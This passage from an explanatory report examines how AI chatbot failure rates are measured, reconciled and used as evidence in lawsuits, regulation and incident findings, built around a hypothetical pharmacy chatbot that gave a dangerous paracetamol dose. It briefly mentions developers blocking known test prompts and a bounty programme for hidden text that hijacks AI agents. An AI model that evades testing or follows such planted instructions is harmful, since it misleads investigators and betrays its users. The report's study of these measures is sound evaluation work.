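|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (the woman's expert) | 12% | | |
| Count only answers of 6 grams or more | 6% | 2 times | 13% |
| Use questions from the logs | 3% | 2 times | 13% |
| Test the repaired version | 0.3% | 10 times | 43% |
| Divide by all dose questions | 0.06% | 5 times | 30% |

The reductions multiply to 200, which is 12% divided by 0.06%. The investigator calculates the last column by dividing the logarithm of each reduction by the logarithm of 200. The repair accounts for the largest share, but it has no bearing on what the chatbot did to the woman. The dispute over the woman's case is therefore about a factor of four, which comes from the prompts and the grading, and the investigator can spend her time on those.

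The order of the changes can affect how much of the difference each one explains. Suppose the repair mostly stopped the chatbot from saying "6 grams" but left the vaguer answers that allow a little more than 4. On the prompts from the woman's expert, the old version fails 12% of the time by the broad definition and 6% by the narrow one, while the repaired version fails 6% and 0.6% of the time. If she changes the definition first, the repair accounts for a factor of ten. If she changes the version first, it accounts for a factor of only two. She should report both factors, or their geometric mean of about 4.5, and say that the repair reduced the worst answers more than the others.

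Calculating the failure rate by each side's method doesn't take many more runs. Only a different prompt or model version requires new outputs, so two prompts and two versions need four sets of runs. The investigator can then grade the same answers by both definitions of failure and use each side's preferred denominator.

If the rates still differ when everything appears to match, an investigator should calculate a confidence interval for the difference to check whether chance could explain it. If chance can't, the two sides are probably running different software, which caused the largest error in OpenAI's replay of its own conversations.

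### Who should do the reconciling

The two sides can agree on a test before either runs it. English courts have a procedure for this in some intellectual property cases, in which a party gives notice of the fact it wants to prove and the experiment it proposes. The Getty judgment (Smith, 2025) has a section on such notices. An agreed protocol stops both sides from choosing their methods after seeing the results, but it doesn't guarantee good data. The publishers and the court spent over eight months on the sample of 20 million conversations, and the parties still dispute whether it is representative. The sides may also compromise on a mix of prompts that represents neither the woman's question nor the customers' usual ones. A developer that knows the prompts can block them, as Stability did, so the parties should test a preserved version or have a third person hold back some prompts until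 the day of the test.

US and English rules also let a court appoint its own expert. The expert has no client to please, and could do the whole reconciliation for less than two rival experts would charge. But a judge who can't follow the statistics may adopt the expert's number along with any mistake in it. Many qualified people have worked for AI companies or hope to. The expert also gets only the access the court orders, and can't measure a retired model that the developer refuses to run. Both sides should therefore get the expert's prompts, outputs and grades, and a chance to challenge them before the judge relies on the result.

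Of the three arrangements, only access to the logs lets investigators count failures among real users. The main problem is that the company usually built the logs, chose what to delete and knows how to search them. In the Times case, OpenAI used an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions in the sample, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses. OpenAI says it limits log sharing to protect its users, which is a real concern.

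An investigator can reduce the conflict by working inside the company's systems and taking out only counts. She should write her own searches and test them on a copy of the logs with a few hundred known failures added. If the searches find 80% of those, she can divide her count by 0.8 to estimate the total. She should also ask how many conversations the company deleted and why, because her searches will miss any wrong doses in them.

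## What a failure rate can prove in court and before a regulator

Two sides that agree on a failure rate may still disagree about what it proves. A regulator wants to know whether the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous doses often enough to matter, and a rate of 3.0% settles that. The woman's lawyers have to show that it gave her a dangerous dose and that the dose put her in hospital. The same rate is weak evidence for them, because 97 answers in 100 were safe.

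### The bus that nobody identified

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Courts have often refused to decide cases on statistics alone, even when the statistics put that probability above 50%.

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit ran the only bus line licensed for that street, and its timetable had a bus there at about that time. The trial judge ruled for the company without sending the case to the jury, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ruling in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). The court reasoned that a private or chartered bus could have used the street, so the evidence showed at most that the "mathematical chances"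 somewhat favored her. The judges wanted evidence that could make someone actually believe the bus was Rapid Transit's.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, pose a puzzle about a Blue Bus Company that owns 70% of the buses in an area where an unidentified bus has hurt someone. Courts typically won't hold the company liable on market share alone. But they will accept a witness who identifies the bus as the company's, even if she is right only 70% of the time, which makes the chance of a mistake 30% in both cases.

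The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a version of this problem famous. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. Anyone picked at random is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that were enough to win a lawsuit, the organizers could sue all 1,000 people one by one and win every case, including those against the ten who had paid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in a 1986 essay that evidence about an individual needs a causal connection to the fact in dispute. In a bus accident, the bus causes the witness to see what she sees, but the accident does not affect the bus company's market share. Enoch and colleagues object that Thomson relied on a causal theory of knowledge that almost all philosophers now reject.

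They prefer a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when you probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it lost, but she doesn't know it until she checks the newspaper. If she had won, the odds would have been the same, but the newspaper would probably have printed her number. Similarly, the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses if a rival's bus had caused the accident, so a verdict based on market share isn't sensitive.

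Enoch and colleagues don't think this alone should make judges reject statistics. They compare a legal system whose courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty with one that convicts fewer innocent people, and argue that anyone choosing for their own children should pick the more accurate one. They argue for caution because of incentives. If courts convicted people because 98% of the crowd were gatecrashers, someone outside the stadium would have no reason to buy a ticket, since the court would convict him anyway.

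Some scholars would treat statistical and eyewitness evidence alike. Ferdinand Schoeman attributed distrust of statistics largely to cognitive biases. A witness who is right 70% of the time misidentifies 30 of every hundred buses, so her evidence is statistical too. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues more narrowly that doubts about what we can know from statistics don't lead neatly to a rule against relying on them in court. Courts haven't been consistent. A Michigan appeals court ruled against Hertz over an accident involving a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

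### When the log is gone

Suppose the chain had deleted the woman's conversation before anyone asked for it. She says the chatbot told her 6 grams, and the chain says the chatbot can't have. The 3.0% failure rate isn't enough to decide the case in her favor, because it is far below 50%. The rate would also have been the same if the chatbot had told her 4 grams, so it doesn't depend on what happened that evening.

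The rate is still useful when combined with her testimony. Suppose 90% of customers who got a dangerous answer would later report one, and 2% of those who got a safe answer would wrongly report a dangerous one, perhaps because they misread "every 6 hours". Of 10,000 customers, 300 get a dangerous answer and 270 of them report it. Of the other 9,700, 194 mistakenly report one. So 270 of the 464 reports, or 58%, are correct.

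| Failure rate | Chance her account is right, if 2% of the others misreport | If only 0.5% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (current version) | 58% | 85% |
| 0.6% (earlier version) | 21% | 52% |

Nobody can measure how often customers misreport as precisely as the investigator can measure the chatbot's failure rate, so the table can't replace a jury's judgment of the woman's honesty and memory. But it does show why the rate matters. Jurors would have good reason to doubt her account if the chatbot had failed in none of 100,000 runs, whereas a 3.0% failure rate makes an error that sounds absurd quite plausible. A text she sent her sister that evening repeating the dose would support her account more than any number of extra runs.

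A court that followed *Smith* might refuse to find for a customer on the failure rate alone, even if the chatbot gave dangerous doses in 90% of runs. But its reasons for refusing would be weaker than in the gatecrasher case. The fault that produces the 90% would also have produced the customer's answer, so the rate has a causal link to the event that market share lacks. The incentives also differ, because a company can lower its chatbot's failure rate by fixing it, while a person at the stadium can't change how many others paid. Enoch and colleagues accept that where their incentive argument doesn't apply, their account gives courts no reason to take statistics less seriously than other evidence.

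Refusing to consider failure rates could even reward companies for deleting logs. US federal judges can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. A new EU directive, which counts software as a product, goes further for products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

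### When the log survives

In the actual pharmacy case, the log contains the wrong answer, so the woman doesn't need a failure rate to prove what the chatbot told her. A Canadian tribunal decided a similar case in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and he had a screenshot. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay him, without needing to know how often the chatbot made the mistake.

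Lawyers still need the rate for other parts of a claim. The chain may argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. But at a failure rate of 3.0%, an afternoon spent testing 100 differently worded questions before the launch would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

Proving notice, meaning that the chain actually knew of the fault, takes different evidence. A failure rate the investigator measured in the autumn doesn't prove that anyone at the chain knew of the fault in the summer. An engineer's email reporting three wrong doses in a trial would prove notice, even though three failures are too few to estimate the rate well.

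The rate is also relevant to whether the chatbot was defective. US plaintiffs who challenge a product's design usually have to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as one for claims about its design. In the pharmacy case, the old leaflet library is an obvious alternative, because the current model failed only 0.7% of the time with it. The chain could answer that the old library was out of date on other medicines, and the investigator would then have to run questions about those medicines too.

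A low rate helps the defense in the same way. If the chatbot had failed once in a million runs, the woman would have been just as badly hurt, but her lawyers would struggle to show that the chain had been careless.

### More than doubled risk

Lawyers in toxic substance cases have long had to argue from a rate to an individual. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular person's disease. Epidemiologists study groups, so their results bear on general causation.

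The "doubled risk" argument connects the two. If a disease is more than twice as common among exposed people as among similar people who weren't exposed, more than half of the cases among the exposed are extra cases. A court that asks whether exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness could therefore say yes. Some US courts have required a ratio above 2, while others treat it as one piece of evidence among several. If $RR$ is the ratio of the two rates, the share of extra cases is

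$$\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

The pharmacy's current version fails 3.0% of the time and the earlier one 0.6%, so the ratio is 5 and the share of failures that are extra is (5 − 1)/5, or 80%. In every 1,000 answers, the current version gives 30 dangerous ones where the earlier version would have given six, so 24 of the 30 are extra. The investigator can give both versions identical questions under identical conditions, which is an advantage over an epidemiologist comparing smokers with non-smokers, who also differ in their jobs, diets and drinking.

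The 80% describes an average over 40 rewordings, so it still isn't the probability that the new version caused this woman's wrong answer. On the incident prompt, which is her own wording, the current version failed 7.0% of the time and the earlier one 4.0%, a ratio of 1.75. The extra failures are therefore 43% of the current version's failures, which is below half. The chain's lawyers would use the incident prompt and the woman's lawyers the rewordings, and they would reach opposite conclusions from the same investigator's results.

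The estimates are also uncertain because of chance. On the incident prompt, with 35 failures against 20, the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.02 to 3.0, so the share could be between 2% and 67%. For the rewordings, the ratio could be between 2.7 and 9.3 and the share between 63% and 89%, even if we treat every run as independent.

The formula also assumes that the people who would have failed anyway are among those who did fail. That makes sense for a disease, since someone whose genes would have given him cancer has the same genes whether or not he smoked. But a chatbot generates each answer anew. The earlier version fails on the woman's wording 4.0% of the time, so she would have had a 96% chance of a safe answer if she had sent her question to it that evening.

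The 96% is the probability that she would have been safe with the earlier version. The 43% is the probability that the spring changes, rather than an older fault, produced her wrong answer, assuming the older faults still occur as often as they did before. The expert should calculate both and let the judge decide which one is legally relevant.

The log may make the argument unnecessary. If it shows that the chatbot fetched the outdated leaflet just before answering, the relevant failure rates are 80% with the leaflet and 1% without it. The first rate is 80 times the second, so about 99% of the failures with the leaflet are beyond what the 1% rate would produce.

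None of these figures covers what happened between the chatbot's answer and the woman's arrival at the hospital. She has to show that she followed the advice and that the pain wouldn't have led her to take 6 grams without it. The relevant evidence is her testimony, a receipt for the tablets and her blood tests, rather than more runs of the chatbot.

### Broken wheels and the meaning of "defect"

Regulators usually don't have to prove what happened to one person. In the early 1960s General Motors fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. The US government ordered the company to warn owners, but it refused, arguing that the wheels failed because owners overloaded their trucks.

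The resulting case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), is still the best precedent for treating a count of failures as proof. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failed wheels. Its statistician projected that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the count to 1,503. GM had installed about 810,000 of these wheels, so that is a failure rate of about 0.19%, or more if some owners never complained.

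The judges held that a vehicle part has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. If the part was designed to last as long as the truck, the government doesn't have to show why it failed. "Significant" means only that the number isn't trivial, and the failures needn't be a large percentage of the parts made. The judges listed the part's failure rate, its importance to safety, and the failure rates of comparable parts as relevant. A 0.19% failure rate therefore matters more for a wheel than for a radio.

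Normal operation includes the ordinary misuse that a manufacturer can foresee. GM's lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But GM could defend itself by proving that gross abuse nobody could have foreseen caused the failures, such as loading 12,000 pounds onto a truck built for about half that. Some of the owners' statements described heavily loaded trucks, so the D.C. Circuit overturned the government's early win and left the question of gross abuse for a trial.

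The investigator already puts prompts from users who set out to make the chatbot misbehave in a separate set from ordinary customers' prompts. A developer that blames deliberate misuse should have to show that it accounts for the failures in question, as GM did.

The government lost a later case against GM in which it had to infer the failures, over cars whose wheels allegedly locked too early during braking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), repeated the 1975 rule that a non-trivial number of failures shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but ruled for GM. The D.C. Circuit, in *United States v. General Motors* (1988), called a case built on circumstantial evidence "starkly different" from one with a record full of broken wheels. A saved output that says "6 grams" is comparable to a broken wheel, whereas a customer's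 complaint that the chatbot "gave bad advice" is circumstantial evidence.

The ruling interprets a vehicle law that Congress wrote to prevent accidents, and the judges said that concepts of fault from damages suits don't control the law's meaning. The ruling therefore doesn't bind a court that hears the woman's claim, and no equivalent US law requires chatbot makers to warn users about defects. The vehicle law does apply to driving software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the controls on its Autopilot system after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

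### Regulators and advertised rates

Consumer protection agencies have acted on failure rates that companies advertised. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure in its marketing. By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low with ordinary runs would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors.

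The US Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which had claimed that its tool could recognize AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the commission, independent testing on general text had found 53% accuracy, hardly better than a coin toss. In both cases the agency only had to compare the advertised rate with the evidence for it, and didn't have to prove harm to any particular customer.

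EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so someone can complain about a single false statement. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The regulator can see that the statement was false without a failure rate, and would need one only to check whether a fix had worked.

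### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

*Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (Covington, 2025) reports that the judge first found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information" (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). So telling users that ChatGPT's failure rate wasn't zero helped OpenAI. The journalist had also asked for the summary repeatedly, according to the ABA Journal, but nobody calculated a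 failure rate from his attempts.

Walters would have lost even if the journalist had believed the summary. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, reports that the judge also rejected the idea that a company whose model sometimes invents facts is automatically liable for each one. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against such errors rules out actual malice.

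Under that reading, a general failure rate proves little, because a company can know that 2% of its model's summaries contain errors without knowing that any particular summary does. A rate for one specific error is stronger evidence of knowledge. If OpenAI had learned that ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement in 30% of runs and had left the fault in place, it would have had a much harder time denying that it knew.

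The pharmacy chain would have trouble relying on *Walters*. The woman's claim is for a physical injury, not defamation, so she wouldn't have to prove actual malice. The chain also set up its chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and a customer who asks it for a dose has more reason to trust the reply than the journalist in *Walters*, who already had the complaint and could check the reply against it.

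### GEMA v. OpenAI

In a German case, lawyers used repeatable outputs to prove what a model contained. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that simple questions, such as asking for the text of a named song, were enough to produce the lyrics. The judges found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

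This reasoning doesn't require a failure rate. A model that had never seen a song but could guess each next word correctly half the time would get 100 words in a row right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. So, as with the Times articles, one long match is enough to show memorization, however many attempts it takes. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store particular texts. The judges rejected this and held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* explains.

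Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the judges found copying both inside the model and in its answers to users. Testing the model can prove the copying inside it, whereas Getty, in its case against Stability AI, also had to show that a real UK user had received a watermarked image. The simple prompts make it hard to blame the user for what the chatbot wrote in its answers. If the songs had appeared only after a thousand elaborate attempts, OpenAI could have argued that the tester had produced the copies.

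### Getting re-run evidence admitted

A US federal judge decides whether jurors hear an expert's results. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling in 1993, judges have also asked whether others can test the method and what its error rate is. Re-runs from a snapshot do well on both questions if the other side can use the snapshot.

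Judges often consult the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. The fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. It is the first to include guides on computer science and on AI. Baker and Hobart (2025) wrote the AI guide, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*. A judge with a disputed failure rate may need Kaye and Stern's (2025) *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* just as much, since most objections to a rate concern sampling. The manual advises judges but doesn't bind them, and lawyers argue over it. Schachtman, in *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, complains that the two law professors who helped write its epidemiology chapter side with plaintiffs' lawyers.

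An older epidemiology guide in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* contains questions for judges that translate easily to chatbots.

| Question about a health study | Matching question about re-runs |
|---|---|
| Was the sample large enough to detect an effect? | Were there enough runs, over enough different wordings? |
| Did the researchers measure exposure reliably? | Did the version, system prompt and leaflets match those of that evening? |
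| Did they have better information on one group than on the other? | Did the graders know which version had written each answer? |
| Did they define the disease clearly and measure it reliably? | Did they fix the definition of failure in advance and check the grader? |

The expert will probably have the most trouble showing that her runs matched that evening's conditions. US judges generally admit an experiment that recreates an event only if its conditions were substantially similar to the original ones. Runs of the preserved snapshot should meet that test, but runs of a successor model probably won't if she presents them as a re-enactment. She might still use those runs to show how an outdated leaflet can mislead a chatbot.

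Federal Rule 407 also affects comparisons. Lawyers can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or the company careless. The rule encourages companies to fix faults without fear that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. So the woman's lawyers couldn't try to prove a defect by telling jurors that the repaired chatbot's failure rate is a tenth of the old one's. They could use that comparison if the chain claimed that a safer chatbot was impossible. They could use the earlier version's 0.6% in any case, because that version existed before she was hurt.

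### Accident reports and damages suits

US law keeps some official findings out of damages suits entirely. For example, nobody may use any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a plane crash or other transport accident as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. This rule lets the board concentrate on preventing accidents rather than deciding who should pay for them, makes companies more willing to cooperate, and stops jurors from simply adopting the board's view of the cause.

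Under the NTSB's regulations, the bar on using NTSB reports in court covers the agency's own reports, which contain its conclusions, but not the factual reports that its investigators write. An airline's opponents can therefore show a jury the measurements from the wreckage and have their own expert explain them.

No similar US law covers AI incidents, so the woman's lawyers could try to use any report on the pharmacy's chatbot that a judge considers reliable. If Congress created an AI investigation board with the same protection, her lawyers couldn't show jurors its finding that the outdated leaflet probably caused the error, but they could use the 2,000 recorded answers if the board released them as facts. The 3.0% failure rate would be harder to classify. Counting the 60 failures is a measurement, but someone had to decide which answers counted as failures and which 40 wordings to test,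 and the chain's lawyers would argue that these decisions make the rate a conclusion.

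## Writing the rate into an official finding

The NTSB's statute, published on govinfo, requires the board to establish the facts, the circumstances and the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. The word "probable" lets the board name a cause without being certain. Its reports separate measurements from conclusions by presenting the factual information first, then an analysis, a numbered list of findings, a short statement of probable cause, and recommendations. The pharmacy's investigator has no such statute, but she can use the same format.

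### Two battery failures in 52,000 flight hours

The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) is a useful model because the case involved a failure rate. On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when these failures occurred.

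Two failures in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. With only two events, the 95% interval is wide, from about one failure per 215,000 hours to one per 7,200 hours, but even its low end is more than 40 times the predicted rate.

The prediction was based on similar cells in industrial use. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had about 14,000 of these cells in service, and none had failed. It estimated a failure rate from that record using a method that the NTSB accepts as normal industry practice. But the NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses on cells in aircraft and in industrial equipment. An investigator who tests a chatbot's successor can make the same mistake, even with correct arithmetic, by applying the successor's failure rate to the original without showing that the two are comparable.

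Boeing had also assumed that a failure in one cell wouldn't spread to the others. It relied on a single test from 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. The NTSB criticized the test partly because it had no "repeated trials". After the fires, the Japan Transport Safety Board and UL, a safety company working for the NTSB, ran five more.

| Tester | Battery temperature | Battery grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
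|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 50–59°F (10–15°C) | No | No |
| UL | 52–57°F (11–14°C) | Yes | No |
| UL | 158°F (70°C) | No | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F (30°C) | No | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F (30°C) | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 158°F (70°C) | Yes | Yes |

Each row is one test, so nobody can calculate a rate for any of these conditions. But the failure spread in both tests at the battery's maximum operating temperature and in neither of the cool ones. GS Yuasa had tested the battery only under conditions where the failure did not spread.

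### How the NTSB worded its conclusions

The NTSB's 11 findings vary in strength. The first rules out overcharging and several other explanations. The second gives the cause as a short circuit "in cell 5 or cell 6", because the damage didn't show which. In the third, the NTSB concluded that the factory's process allowed defects that "could lead to" short circuits, but not that any did. In the ninth, it concluded that unclear links between the certification documents "likely contributed" to a missed test.

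The statement of probable cause has two sentences. The first describes the physical event, an internal short circuit that spread from cell to cell. The second attributes the incident to Boeing not writing design requirements to limit the worst effects of a short circuit, and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) not noticing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability. It made 18 new recommendations, 15 to the FAA, two to Boeing and one to GS Yuasa.

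The failure rate appears in the NTSB's analysis but not in its findings or probable cause. The NTSB didn't need it there because it could examine a burned battery and identify a design fault.

Japan's board had less evidence. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the board found no specific cause for the All Nippon failure, though it judged that heat in one cell had "very likely" started it. The board still made recommendations to the FAA and Boeing.

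### Two kinds of finding

A single-event finding and a rate-based one differ in almost everything except the incident that prompted them.

| | Single-event finding | Rate-based finding |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The log, the leaflet, interviews and hospital records | The snapshot, the prompts and thousands of graded answers |
| Certainty | Near certain about what the chatbot wrote, less so about why | An interval that holds for stated conditions |
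| What would refute it | A falsified log, or proof that she never took the tablets | A repeat of the test with a clearly different rate, or a flaw in the prompts or grading |
| Whom it warns | Anyone whose chatbot uses the same leaflet | Everyone who asks this chatbot about paracetamol |
| Remedy it supports | Replace the leaflet and compensate the woman | Take the chatbot offline, set a limit and re-test |

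Ten thousand correct answers wouldn't refute the finding that the woman read "6 grams" that evening. A second injured customer wouldn't refute a failure rate of 3.0% either, because that rate implies hundreds of wrong answers a year. To challenge the 7.0% on the incident prompt, the chain's expert would have to run the test again. With another 500 runs, chance alone would usually give a result between about 4% and 10%. A result of 1% would mean that one of the two tests was faulty or that the two experts tested different systems.

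Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many. An investigator doesn't have to choose if she writes one finding about the event and another about the rate, such as one injured woman and an estimated 600 dangerous answers a year. METR's Hugging Face report, which relies largely on counts, also combines an account of one week with figures for how many agents took part.

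### Is a 3% failure rate a cause?

An investigator might write that the woman was hurt because "the model fails 3% of the time on such questions". One objection is that this describes a standing condition. A warehouse fire needs oxygen, but investigators don't blame the oxygen, because it was also there on the days when nothing burned. Likewise, the 3.0% failure rate applied to every customer since the spring, including the 97 in 100 who got a safe answer, so it can't explain why this woman got an unsafe one.

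The objection is also practical. Any system that involves chance has some failure rate above zero, so "the model sometimes fails" would be the cause of every chatbot incident, and nobody could act on it the way they can act on a finding about a decision. The chain changed its leaflet library without testing the chatbot, so it didn't know the failure rate. If it had known the rate and kept the chatbot online anyway, the cause would be its decision to tolerate the risk. In both cases, the investigator can name who should do something differently, as the NTSB did with Boeing and the FAA.

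The opposing view is that the propensity to fail is itself the cause. tianpan.co's *From a Bug to a Behavior Rate*, a post on an engineering blog, gives the example of an AI agent that told a customer a refund would take seven hours instead of seven days. In 100 replays, the agent answered "seven days" 98 times and "by end of day" twice, and never repeated the error. The post argues that the bug, if there is one, lies in the distribution of answers and not in the record of that one conversation. (A hundred clean replays are still compatible with a rate of up to 3%, so the customer may not have been as unlucky as it seems.)

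On this view, looking for a further trigger is a mistake. Physicists explain a radioactive atom's decay by its half-life, and most accept that nothing else determines when it decays. The chatbot's propensity to fail also passes the usual test for a cause, since lowering it means fewer people get hurt. A careless decision doesn't pass by itself. A chain that tested nothing but happened to install a good library would have hurt almost nobody, and a chain could reform all its procedures while its chatbot kept failing 3.0% of the time.

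Formal theories of causation don't settle the matter. According to *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025), the original definition of an "actual cause", the cause of one particular outcome, applies only to deterministic systems, and systems involving chance need a broader one. Many philosophers suggest that a cause is something that raises the probability of its effect. By that test, the spring changes count as a cause, because they raised the failure rate on the woman's wording from 4.0% to 7.0%.

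The comparison with oxygen is weaker than it looks, because investigators do mention oxygen when there was too much of it, as in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, when the cabin was full of pure oxygen. The test is whether the condition was normal. A failure rate of 3.0% wasn't normal for the chatbot, since the earlier version failed 0.6% of the time, and the investigator can trace most of the increase to the new library. If the earlier version and every competitor had also failed 3.0% of the time, she would have no change to blame and could only question the decision to let a chatbot give doses at all.

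The two views differ most when nobody made a bad decision. Suppose a company measures a failure rate of one in a million, publishes it, and gets a regulator's approval on good evidence that pharmacists make errors more often. A customer then gets a wrong dose. An investigator who accepts only decisions as causes has to find fault with someone or report no cause, while one who also accepts propensities as causes can truthfully write that a known and accepted risk came about.

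The chain's decision raised the failure rate, and the higher rate made the woman's wrong answer more likely. The pharmacy's investigator can state both in the NTSB's two-sentence form. She shouldn't give the 3.0% alone as the probable cause, because a reader couldn't tell whether that rate was unusual or who could have lowered it.

### What the finding has to state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
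| System and dates | The model version, system prompt, settings, filters and leaflets, with the dates of the incident and the tests |
| Snapshot or substitute | Whether the tests used the preserved system and, if not, what was different |
| Failure | The definition, when investigators fixed it, who graded the answers and how often the graders erred |
| Prompts | Where they came from, how many there were, their weights and when investigators fixed them |
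| Counts | Runs and failures for each set of prompts |
| Interval | The range, the method, and whether it covers only these prompts or similar ones too |
| Comparison rates | Results for earlier versions, other models or people under the same conditions |
| Exposure | How many people sent such prompts, and the source of that figure |
| Limits | What investigators didn't test or couldn't recover |

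The tianpan.co post suggests covering the last item in a section called "What We Could Not Determine". It would list the conditions investigators couldn't reconstruct, why they couldn't, and the changes that will preserve those conditions next time.

Exposure is easy to leave out because only the company may know it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, catalogs publicly disclosed failures by AI agents. Like METR's list of 44 incidents, it can't show how common the failures are, because it samples public disclosures rather than agent runs. Its counts partly reflect who publishes, and a single research site supplied the largest block of records. An attack gets one record whether it had one victim or thousands.

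Readers can repair some omissions themselves. If the interval is missing, anyone can calculate one from the runs and failures for each prompt. But a rate is unusable if:

- nobody recorded how many runs there were, or someone left out the runs that went well
- readers can't tell which version of the system the investigators tested
- the investigators wrote the definition of failure after seeing the results and didn't keep the outputs, so nobody can grade them again
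- a model graded the answers and its false alarms could account for all the failures

A failure rate measured on a substitute system can be reported only as a rate for that substitute. If investigators chose prompts because those prompts had failed, the measured rate is fair for those prompts but not for the whole chatbot.

### Templates that ask for a rate

The closest published template is the standard AI Flaw Report in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). It is meant for outside researchers who find a problem to record the system, the time, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel also recommend including statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. An investigator's finding needs more, including the exposure and a comparison rate.

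Forms in current use are less consistent. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they collected from seven to 53 pieces of information each. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. With only the name, nobody could re-run the pharmacy's incident prompt on the right version. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents, so they propose their own reporting template.

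OpenAI (2026) pays outsiders who report safety problems in its products. For reports that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent, it requires the behavior to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement gives no minimum number of attempts. In ten attempts, a hijack that works 40% of the time would reach the threshold by chance 37% of the time, and one that works 50% of the time would miss it 38% of the time.

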